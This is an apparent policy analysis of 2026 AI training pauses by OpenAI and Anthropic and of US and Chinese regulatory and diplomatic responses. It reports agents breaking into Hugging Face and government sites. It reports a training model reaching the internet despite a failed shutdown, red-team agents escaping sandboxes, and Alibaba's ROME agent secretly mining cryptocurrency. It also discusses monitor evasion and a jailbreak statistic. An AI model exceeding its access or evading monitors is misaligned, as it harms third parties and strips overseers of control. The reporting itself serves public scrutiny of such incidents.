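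| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to build its successors | Other uses of the model | 14 days per model, possibly longer in future |

OpenAI's announcement left some dates vague. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, relaying *The Guardian*, reports that the company would not say when the slowdown began. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs continued throughout. A later OpenAI post, *Path to Astra*, gives the restart date for the largest run.

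Anthropic's summer pause became public on 31 August. It followed disclosures that Claude had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during tests, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety rules.

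OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, ending its September pause, but announced this only on 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The immediate cause of the pause was probably an incident on 20 September, when a model in training got limited internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, because the 11-day pause began that day. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) instead links the pause to agents that had entered government websites without permission.

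Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes that day and that a person began to review it three minutes later. The training run continued for about another two and a half hours because an automatic shutdown failed and staff were confused about what had happened. In August OpenAI had told its staff to stop the activity behind any top-priority alert that they could not dismiss within 30 minutes. If this alert was top-priority, staff took about five times as long as the rule allows.

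During the pause, OpenAI had AI agents attack its new defences. The agents escaped from their isolated environments and reached the live internet, and OpenAI repaired the flaws they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's own modest conclusion that it found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

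GPT-6.1 Astra raised a different problem. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour. Customers want an agent that keeps trying, but persistence had also driven the July attack. On 20 July OpenAI had described another new model that often looked for ways around its restrictions where earlier models would have stopped. Holding back a release in such a case loses the company sales, because buyers would pay for that persistence.

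Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident preceded the company's November delay. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that the company had postponed full internal use of one frontier model and suspended public releases of new ones, but gives no dates for either step.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped in February

Anthropic's pauses are surprising because only months earlier it had weakened its promise to pause training. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards were not good enough for what its models could do. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

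Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He did not single out China.

Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, told the magazine that he understood the change but took it as a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually without any single moment that raises alarm. Another weakness is that the new condition leaves Anthropic to judge whether its own lead is significant. In a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners, Anthropic will usually conclude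 that it is not.

The summer pause doesn't fit the new policy's reasoning well, because Anthropic was in a tight contest with OpenAI at the time, although OpenAI's announcement 13 days earlier may have made it easier for Anthropic to announce its pause. The November delay fits better because Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis' index at the start of that month, so Anthropic could plausibly claim the kind of lead its policy requires.

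### The calls for a slower pace

By September the chief executives were arguing for restraint across the industry. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival developers, though agreement could be hard to reach (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The article's headline suggests that some of the press mocked the idea.

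Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the first step alone, that Altman promised to match it, and that Elon Musk, whose company develops Grok, posted "Dario is right". An employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, made the same general plea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, however, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

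Evaluators can tell the public whether a company keeps its safety promises, but they do not slow any company down. The step that Anthropic and OpenAI accepted was therefore the one that least weakened their competitive positions against each other. METR began to fill the role at Anthropic after an agreement in October, and in November it published a finding that AI assistance was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

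Amodei published a sequel on 30 November, along with the news of Anthropic's delay. He now thought that only a law could make every company comply. As UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains, he wants companies to assess risks before they train a model, use it internally or sell it. The government or licensed independent testers would examine models, and a regulator could forbid the release of a dangerous one. Requiring assessments before training or internal use would have covered the main model in the July breach, which rules about commercial release would have missed because OpenAI never planned to sell it.

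He still rejected a complete stop, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons was that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. These limits would be hard to enforce until someone can measure that difference in intelligence.

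### How much the companies gave up

Two leading developers stopped valuable work while their rivals carried on, although a simple prisoner's dilemma would predict no pauses. Part of the reason must be that carrying on was also risky for the companies themselves. A second breach on the scale of July's could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and harsher regulation. In that sense, OpenAI was making repairs as well as showing restraint, much as an airline does when it grounds a type of aircraft after a crash.

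The pauses were also short. OpenAI's two general halts to reinforcement learning lasted 25 days in all. On Epoch AI's index, its best score rose by 9.4 points in the 259 days between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. At that rate, 25 days without any progress would cost it:

25 × 9.4 / 259 ≈ 0.9 points

That is about a third of its lead over Google in the spring, and just over a tenth of its lead over Moonshot. The same calculation gives about 1.5 points for Anthropic's six weeks. Both figures are probably too high, because research and smaller training runs continued. But they exclude the work that a delayed model would have done on its successors, which could become the larger loss if AI keeps speeding up AI research.

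Some of the burden will last longer. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors, so with a fixed number of chips it could run those models about a sixth less. Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, was transferring more than 100 other employees, and fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its internal systems.

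Other facts make the sacrifice look smaller. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra between its two training pauses. By 11 September, demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, so it might have been able to use chips freed by a training pause to meet that demand. Anthropic's new 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei himself recommends. Anthropic had also completed its record $81 billion share sale 11 days before it announced the delay.

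### Whether the rival was American or Chinese

Most of the evidence about timing points to American rivals. *The Guardian*, as relayed by The Insider, describes OpenAI and Anthropic as racing each other to build the strongest models and prepare for the stock market. Altman wanted other developers to slow down with him. In August, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's pause with an acceleration at Meta. UNN attributes the shortness of Anthropic's 14-day wait to investors' demands for new models and to the fear of falling behind.

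Chinese developers kept releasing models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the same week that Hugging Face announced the breach, and Kimi K3.1 Pro by early November. But with a lead of four to eight months, an American company could delay by six weeks and still be ahead of them, losing between about a sixth and a third of its lead. An American competitor a few weeks behind could overtake it in that time.

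China matters more to the companies' refusal to consider stopping altogether than to the length of their pauses. Amodei's warning about authoritarian states is an argument against stopping that would apply even if every American developer agreed to stop, but it does not explain why Anthropic waits 14 days and not 60. The federal law he proposes would bind OpenAI, Google and Meta but not Moonshot. It would help Anthropic slow down only if the competitors it most needs to restrain are American, so his proposal suggests that American rivals are the ones limiting Anthropic from month to month.

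## How Washington and Beijing answered the incidents of 2026

Amodei published his first call to pace frontier AI development on Saturday 12 September. By Monday evening both governments had replied, and neither had offered to slow down. Trump said on Sunday that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned on Monday that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance.

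### What they said about slowing down

Trump spent September dismissing calls to regulate AI. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) opens with his claim that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". In a phone call to Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, he said that robots would not take over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before Xi's visit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." He almost certainly meant leaving AI unregulated rather than freezing its development, because the day after the summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

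Trump's tone changed in November. On the 3rd his party lost the House and the Senate, a result that CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026) calls an extraordinary repudiation. In his *60 Minutes* interview, broadcast on the 8th, he agreed to work with Democrats on AI safety and said "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) notes that he left unclear how much regulation he would accept.

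Ross Douthat, interviewing Trump, mentioned that some AI executives themselves see a 10 per cent chance of the technology destroying humanity. Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA* reports that Trump thought the risk less real than people claim and said the Justice Department could manage it. He had told the head of one large AI company, whom he did not name, to get ready for prison. Prosecution would come after the event, and it might not work for accidents like July's, because the main federal hacking law punishes people who break into computers intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to break into Hugging Face.

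Eleven days later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. The two November statements are consistent if the guardrails he has in mind are light and purely American. He accepts some international commitments on AI. Four days before the speech, the United States and nine partners, including India, Japan and Britain, had signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains. Those commitments help the signatories build AI and keep it from others, whereas the rules he rejected would have limited what American companies could build.

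Beijing's position is harder to pin down, because its officials rarely mention speed. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) reports that Guo also asked all parties to promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all". He did not mention the summer's break-ins or say that China would refuse to slow down, so the refusal has to be inferred from what China is doing. At the same press conference, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), Guo described Xi's new proposals to the BRICS group of emerging economies, including an open-source AI community that China would pioneer. China would be unlikely to promise its developers' models to a dozen other countries in the same week if it were preparing to slow those developers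 down.

At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he repeated the point in Shenzhen, where he asked for coordination on AI security risks. He had already called for AI to be "secure and controllable" in a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, according to China's Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026). That was the day after Hugging Face announced its break-in and four days before anyone outside knew whose agents were responsible, so his position was not a response to the incidents. It also does not commit China to any particular pace of development, since a developer can promise human control and still train its next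 model as fast as its chips allow.

Translation adds some confusion because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. The head of the Ministry of State Security recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI *anquan* risks. An American safety researcher might take that to mean escaped AI agents, but a minister whose job is catching spies and protecting the Communist Party's rule may also have had leaks and hostile propaganda in mind.

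### What Washington required of companies

The main federal response was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, its main elements are internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. It does not require companies to report accidents, so it would not have revealed the July breach any sooner.

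The accord resembles American accounting law. Since 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act has required listed companies to have internal controls over their accounts, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison, and a public body inspects the auditors. Financial auditors also have an agreed standard to check accounts against, which AI auditors mostly lack. The accord may still acquire some legal force indirectly, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers. A signatory that claimed an audit it never commissioned would risk such action.

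On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term and knows how audits and disclosure work. But his current job is mostly about foreign threats, and a new title alone does not let him inspect a laboratory or stop a training run. Only Congress can grant such powers, unless officials can stretch an existing law, as Lutnick did with export law in June.

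The official inquiries can at least compel companies to produce evidence. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. The investigation was probably not a response to the Hugging Face breach, because Axios reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. In September, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach. A year earlier, he and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal had proposed a law that would require developers to submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, or face fines of at least $1 million a day. If the law applied only to models being released to customers, it too would have missed the model behind the July attack.

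Some members of Congress want to go much further. VOA reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wrote in late November that the priority must be to "pause advanced AI development with urgency" and ban superintelligence, without waiting until 2027. Senator Bernie Sanders had called in December 2025 for a moratorium on new data centres, which would slow AI indirectly. Ansari's timetable was unrealistic because Republicans kept control of both chambers until January. After that, Democrats can hold hearings and pass bills in the House, but Trump can veto a pause, and overriding him requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

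The binding American rules on incidents are therefore state laws. Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, companies must report incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. If there is imminent danger to life, they must warn whichever authority can best respond, such as the police, within 24 hours. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. The reports are confidential, though from 2027 the office will publish an anonymised annual summary. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a trivial sum for a company of Anthropic's size, so the law depends mainly on companies' fear for their reputations.

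New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The reports will go to a new office in the state's financial regulator.

The federal government has been trying to eliminate laws like these. Lautier points out that in a December 2025 executive order, Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and David Sacks, then his AI adviser, to prepare a single federal law to replace them. A uniform rule would help companies, which could otherwise face fifty definitions of an incident. On 9 September, OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules. But striking down the state laws before Congress passes a federal one would leave the United States with no general duty to report AI accidents.

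### What Beijing required of companies

China has no single AI law. Legal duties relating to AI are spread across rules for networks, AI services and particular products, most of them issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

The strictest deadlines are in the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. They sort incidents into four grades and require a report for the top three. An incident is "relatively major", the third grade, if, for example, it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000). Operators of critical infrastructure then have one hour to report, and most other network operators have four. An operator that does not yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and add the rest later. It must file a full account within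 30 days of dealing with the incident. The measures also offer leniency to operators that took reasonable precautions and reported promptly, which should make operators slightly more willing to report honestly.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
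| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| China, incident measures | Operators of critical infrastructure | Relatively major cybersecurity incident or worse | 1 hour |
| China, incident measures | Most other network operators | The same | 4 hours |
| China, vulnerability rules of 2021 | Makers of network products | A security flaw in their own product | 2 days |

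OpenAI's staff linked the Hugging Face intrusion to their own agents on 20 July. If the breach counted as a critical safety incident, California's reporting deadline would have been 4 August, and New York's would have been 23 July if its law had been in force. China's four-hour deadline would have passed the same day. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before both American deadlines. The longer delay was the eight days between the start of the attack and OpenAI's first alarm. None of these deadlines would have shortened it, because they run only from when someone notices an incident.

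The Chinese measures also apply to a different party, the organisation whose own networks or data are harmed. If a Chinese laboratory's agents broke into a Chinese hospital, the hospital would clearly have to report it, but it is doubtful that the laboratory would. A break-in that exposed some access keys and did little financial damage might fall below the third grade anyway. California's law allows much more time for reporting but puts the duty on the developer, which is usually the only party that knows an agent was involved.

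A second group of rules applies before launch. Under measures from 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register its model if the service could influence public opinion, which most chatbots can. By the end of March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 services. The accompanying national standard requires a company to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless questions, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups, including threats to "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and violations of individual rights, but it doesn't list a model's ability to hack other people's servers.

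China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024 and revised in September 2025, addresses loss of control. The first edition warned that future systems might acquire outside resources, copy themselves and try to take control from people. The revised edition made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The framework discusses the danger more frankly than Trump has, but it is guidance and carries no penalties.

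Beijing has also begun to regulate particular kinds of AI product. Xiao Qian, a vice dean at Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance, told Global Times that China has a fairly complete system of AI rules, with specific ones for agents and for human-like AI. The rules on human-like services took effect on 15 July 2026. In response, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable custom human-like agents as the date approached, the *South China Morning Post* reported. In February, the industry ministry had warned that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that acts on a user's computer, could expose users to attack if they set it up badly. The ministry told organisations to check their access controls but did not ban the software. These rules and warnings are aimed at products already in use, whereas the July breach came from an internal test, which the 2023 measures would not cover.

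### What Chinese developers disclose

The most revealing Chinese incident report came from researchers linked to Alibaba. *Let It Flow*, a technical paper from December 2025, describes how they trained an agent called ROME to write code and use software tools. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers, including attempts to probe the internal network and patterns typical of cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside intruder. When the alerts kept returning, they compared the alert times with the training records and found that the agent was responsible. It had opened a hidden connection to an outside address and diverted some of the training chips to mining, although nobody had asked it to do these things and they didn't help with its tasks.

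This happened more than six months before the Hugging Face breach and followed much the same course. Reinforcement learning produced unwanted behaviour, a general security alarm detected it, and the staff took some time to believe that their own system was the cause. The researchers deserve credit for their candour, but they disclosed the incident voluntarily, in a small part of a long paper about training methods. The Chinese reporting measures would probably not have required a report, since the agent seems to have done little damage outside Alibaba's own machines.

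Chinese labs publish fewer safety tests than American labs, but some are available. In a September 2025 *Nature* article, DeepSeek rated the built-in safety of its R1 model as moderate, similar to that of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and better with an outside filter. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework for frontier risks in 2025 and used it to test Chinese and foreign models for dangers including hacking, biological weapons and uncontrolled AI research. It found that none crossed its "red lines", though some passed its lower warning thresholds. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed voluntary commitments to test their models and be more open about safety.

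The leading Chinese companies had mostly not said in advance which dangerous abilities would make them stop. By METR's count in December 2025, 12 companies worldwide had published such policies, and none was Chinese. The same month, the Future of Life Institute graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic and OpenAI got C+, Z.ai and DeepSeek got D, and Alibaba Cloud got D−. The grades partly measure how much a company publishes, which favours firms used to writing for Western safety researchers. Meta and xAI did no better than Z.ai, so not every American company outscored the Chinese ones.

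Outsiders can test a released Chinese model, and can test an open-weight one very thoroughly. In September 2025 the American testing centre CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. But outsiders cannot see how a model behaved before release. The CAC publishes the names of registered services but not their test results, and incident reports go to the authorities. Nobody abroad can therefore tell whether a Chinese company has ever reported an escaped agent, or whether the rules have never been triggered.

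Outsiders in the United States can learn only somewhat more about incidents, since California's reports are confidential too and Google disclosed its break-ins after a newspaper asked about them. But reporters, lawsuits and Senate inquiries make silence riskier for American companies, which may help explain why the summer's disclosed break-ins all involved American developers. Chinese laboratories also have fewer chips and so run fewer agents, but ROME suggests that their training can produce the same behaviour.

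### How each government invoked the other

Trump cites China as the reason not to slow down on AI. "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," he told CBS, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. He went further at the Los Angeles conference, where he suggested that people who criticised AI were helping those who did not want it to happen, possibly including China. By that reasoning, raising a safety concern could help a rival. The suggestion is also hard to reconcile with his claim, later the same month, that China agreed with him about leaving AI alone.

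Chinese officials say that American talk of safety is a cover for holding China back. They seldom argue that China must hurry because America is hurrying. A Global Times editorial called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, full of provisions to contain China. The accusation is polemical but has some basis, because the essay called for global restraint and also for keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by the Los Angeles Times, asked more calmly what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power.

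The essay was also badly timed. On 8 September, four days before it appeared, three American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), China's Ministry of Commerce called the charge groundless, said many AI companies used distillation, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly. So Guo was replying to what looked from Beijing like the second American attack on China's AI industry in a week.

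An American slowdown could make Chinese suspicion worse. Hindustan Times' *China fears being caught in the crossfire of American politics*, an article from *The Economist*, reports that Chinese analysts expect any American limits on domestic laboratories to come with matching steps against Chinese ones, mainly cutting off chips and chipmaking tools. Without those steps, the politicians behind the limits would be accused of handing China victory. The analysts admit in private that Chinese companies would suffer badly without American chips, although officials say in public that they do not want the chips. An American senator might therefore see a domestic pause combined with tighter chip controls as fair to both sides, while Beijing would see it as a blockade. This gives scholars in Beijing a practical reason to prefer Trump's permissive approach, even though many of them are alarmed by AI.

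### Does China really have "no guardrails"?

Trump's claim is false as he stated it. Chinese law requires a company to undergo an assessment before it opens a chatbot to the public, and the United States has no federal equivalent. Chinese network operators must also report serious incidents within hours. Douthat objected that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state. Trump answered that in China whatever Xi says is law, which concedes most of the point. The Chinese government can also stop a company without using an AI rule. In November 2020 it halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before the shares were due to start trading.

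The claim is stronger when narrowed to limits on training and on the most dangerous abilities, which are what Americans who fear losing the race care about. Chinese law has few binding limits on either. No Chinese rule sets a maximum size for a training run, and the mandatory tests focus far more on forbidden content than on hacking skill. A Chinese developer can spend weeks making its model avoid political subjects and still be free to train an agent that breaks into servers. That work delays product releases more than it slows research.

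But the federal government has no such limits either. California's rules are more demanding on the risks that came to light in July, because they cover models used inside a company and models that deceive their own developers. If Trump worries that American developers face restrictions their Chinese rivals do not, SB 53 is his best example. The law does not require anyone to slow down, though, and writing a few reports a year will not put American companies far behind their Chinese rivals.

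### Is Beijing the more cautious government?

Admirers of the Chinese rules sometimes claim the opposite, and they also have evidence. Beijing regulated chatbots in 2023, while Congress was still holding hearings. China's official framework describes loss of control plainly, and Xi has raised the subject repeatedly, whereas Trump called the danger a hoax. China is clearly the stricter country for a company launching a consumer product.

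The evidence suggests that China was less cautious about frontier development. Between July and early December, no major Chinese developer announced a pause comparable to OpenAI's or Anthropic's, and the government did not publicly ask for one. Moonshot kept releasing stronger models, and Beijing kept its plan to have AI devices and agents in use almost everywhere by 2030. The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which 29 countries joined as founding members in July, is meant to spread AI as well as govern it, and China promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses and seminars. Open-weight release is especially hard to reconcile with caution about dangerous abilities, because it cannot be undone.

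China's refusal to slow down is weaker evidence of recklessness than the same refusal would be from the leading country. A joint slowdown would keep China several months behind, and the American proposals would leave the chip controls in force. The most advanced models are also American, so a cautious official in Beijing could reasonably think the Americans should stop first. But no published Chinese rule clearly requires laboratories to contain their agents properly during tests, even though such a rule would cause little delay and need no American consent.

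Beijing may be best described as cautious about AI's effects on Chinese society and much less cautious about how capable the technology becomes. That could change. According to *China's Jensen Huang Caper*, an opinion column in the Hindustan Times, Beijing has drafted rules to halt exports of open-weight models if necessary. If officials used such a power to stop Moonshot from releasing a model because it was too good at hacking, they would give up foreign users and influence for the sake of safety. But they could equally use it to keep Americans from getting a strong model, and the two decisions would look much the same from abroad.

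## The AI dialogue and incident channel agreed in 2026

Neither government was willing to slow down, but in September 2026 both agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to set up a channel for serious incidents. Their officials had already held a first round of talks. A second was due in November, but by early December neither government appears to have announced that it took place. The channel was probably not working yet.

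### From Beijing in May to Washington in September

The May summit in Beijing mainly produced a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and AI was at most a minor result. The Straits Times credits the May and September summits together with an agreement to improve communication about AI risks, but doesn't specify what each produced. Anything the presidents agreed about AI in May was probably general, because China's commerce ministry describes a later meeting as the first AI dialogue, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

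That meeting took place in New York around the weekend of 19 and 20 September, during the eighth round of trade talks. Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话；第八轮经贸磋商达成了多项共识* reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Bessent focused on creating the channel. Trump and Xi then endorsed the plan during Xi's state visit of 23 to 25 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports no major breakthrough from the visit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

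Security officials and diplomats led the only AI talks of the Biden years, whereas Bessent and He are economic officials. This has advantages, because the two men hold trade talks often and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes Bessent as the lead American official on relations with China. But neither man's main job is investigating computer break-ins. Mint also reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule on remote access to chips, so Beijing's counterpart on AI safety helped produce a rule that Beijing strongly opposes. If the two sides want to bargain over chips and safety together, Bessent and He are well placed to do it. If the bargaining fails, however, the AI dialogue could stop along with the trade talks, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027.

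### What the two texts say

The American account of the September agreement is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and Tulsa Today (2026) reprints much of it. The Chinese account is *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| | American text | Chinese text |
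|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Choice of term | Both leaders agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not mentioned |

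The American and Chinese texts differ only slightly on the date. An October meeting would have fit the American text but not the Chinese one, and a December meeting would fit neither.

The difference in names could matter more. Superintelligence in the researchers' sense does not exist yet, so a channel limited to it would cover no incidents today. Trump uses the term for AI in general, so his officials presumably mean the channel to cover present models. But the American text applies the term to "the applicable emerging technologies" without listing them, so a government that wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that the system involved was too ordinary to be covered.

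Both texts also leave out most of what an official would need to know in an emergency:

- which incidents are serious enough to report;
- who sends and receives the warnings;
- what a warning must contain;
- whether the other government has to reply.

EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not explain what happens after an alert. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) adds that the White House gave no start date for the channel.

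The missing threshold is the easiest gap to excuse, because the Moscow hotline of 1963 had no list of emergencies either, and a rigid definition might exclude a new kind of accident. The lack of named staff is more serious, because a warning is useless if it reaches an office that cannot act on it. The governments may have settled such details privately, and it would be normal to keep procedures secret, but Bessent was still describing the channel as unfinished in November.

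### Whether the dialogue met again in November

In his speech of 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should help prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he said the governments "are establishing" the channel.

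The Taiwanese newspaper site udn reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed the next round for 27 November and had discussed the agenda and participants several times, online and in person. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. In it, Gilad Abiri wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. That would fit Bessent's plan to compare tests, but the main model in the July breach was never meant for release, so the discussion would also have to cover models that companies use only internally.

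Beijing announced its other meetings with Washington fairly quickly. It reported the first AI dialogue by 24 September, within a week. The Board of Trade met by video on 13 November, and the commerce ministry announced this six days later. The board's farm working group met on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry announced that the next day, according to Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade*. Even the two militaries' talks on safety at sea and in the air, held in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, were publicised on the last day, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026).

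By 4 December, a week after the planned AI round of 27 November, there had apparently been no announcement about it. There is no good evidence that the round took place, and no public sign that the channel had opened. The round may have been postponed, or the two sides may have met without announcing it because they had discussed sensitive incidents. udn's report treats the round as separate from Trump and Xi's talks about AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, though those talks could generously be counted as the promised exchange.

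### What the presidents said about military AI in Shenzhen

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". AsiaOne reports that he called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement.

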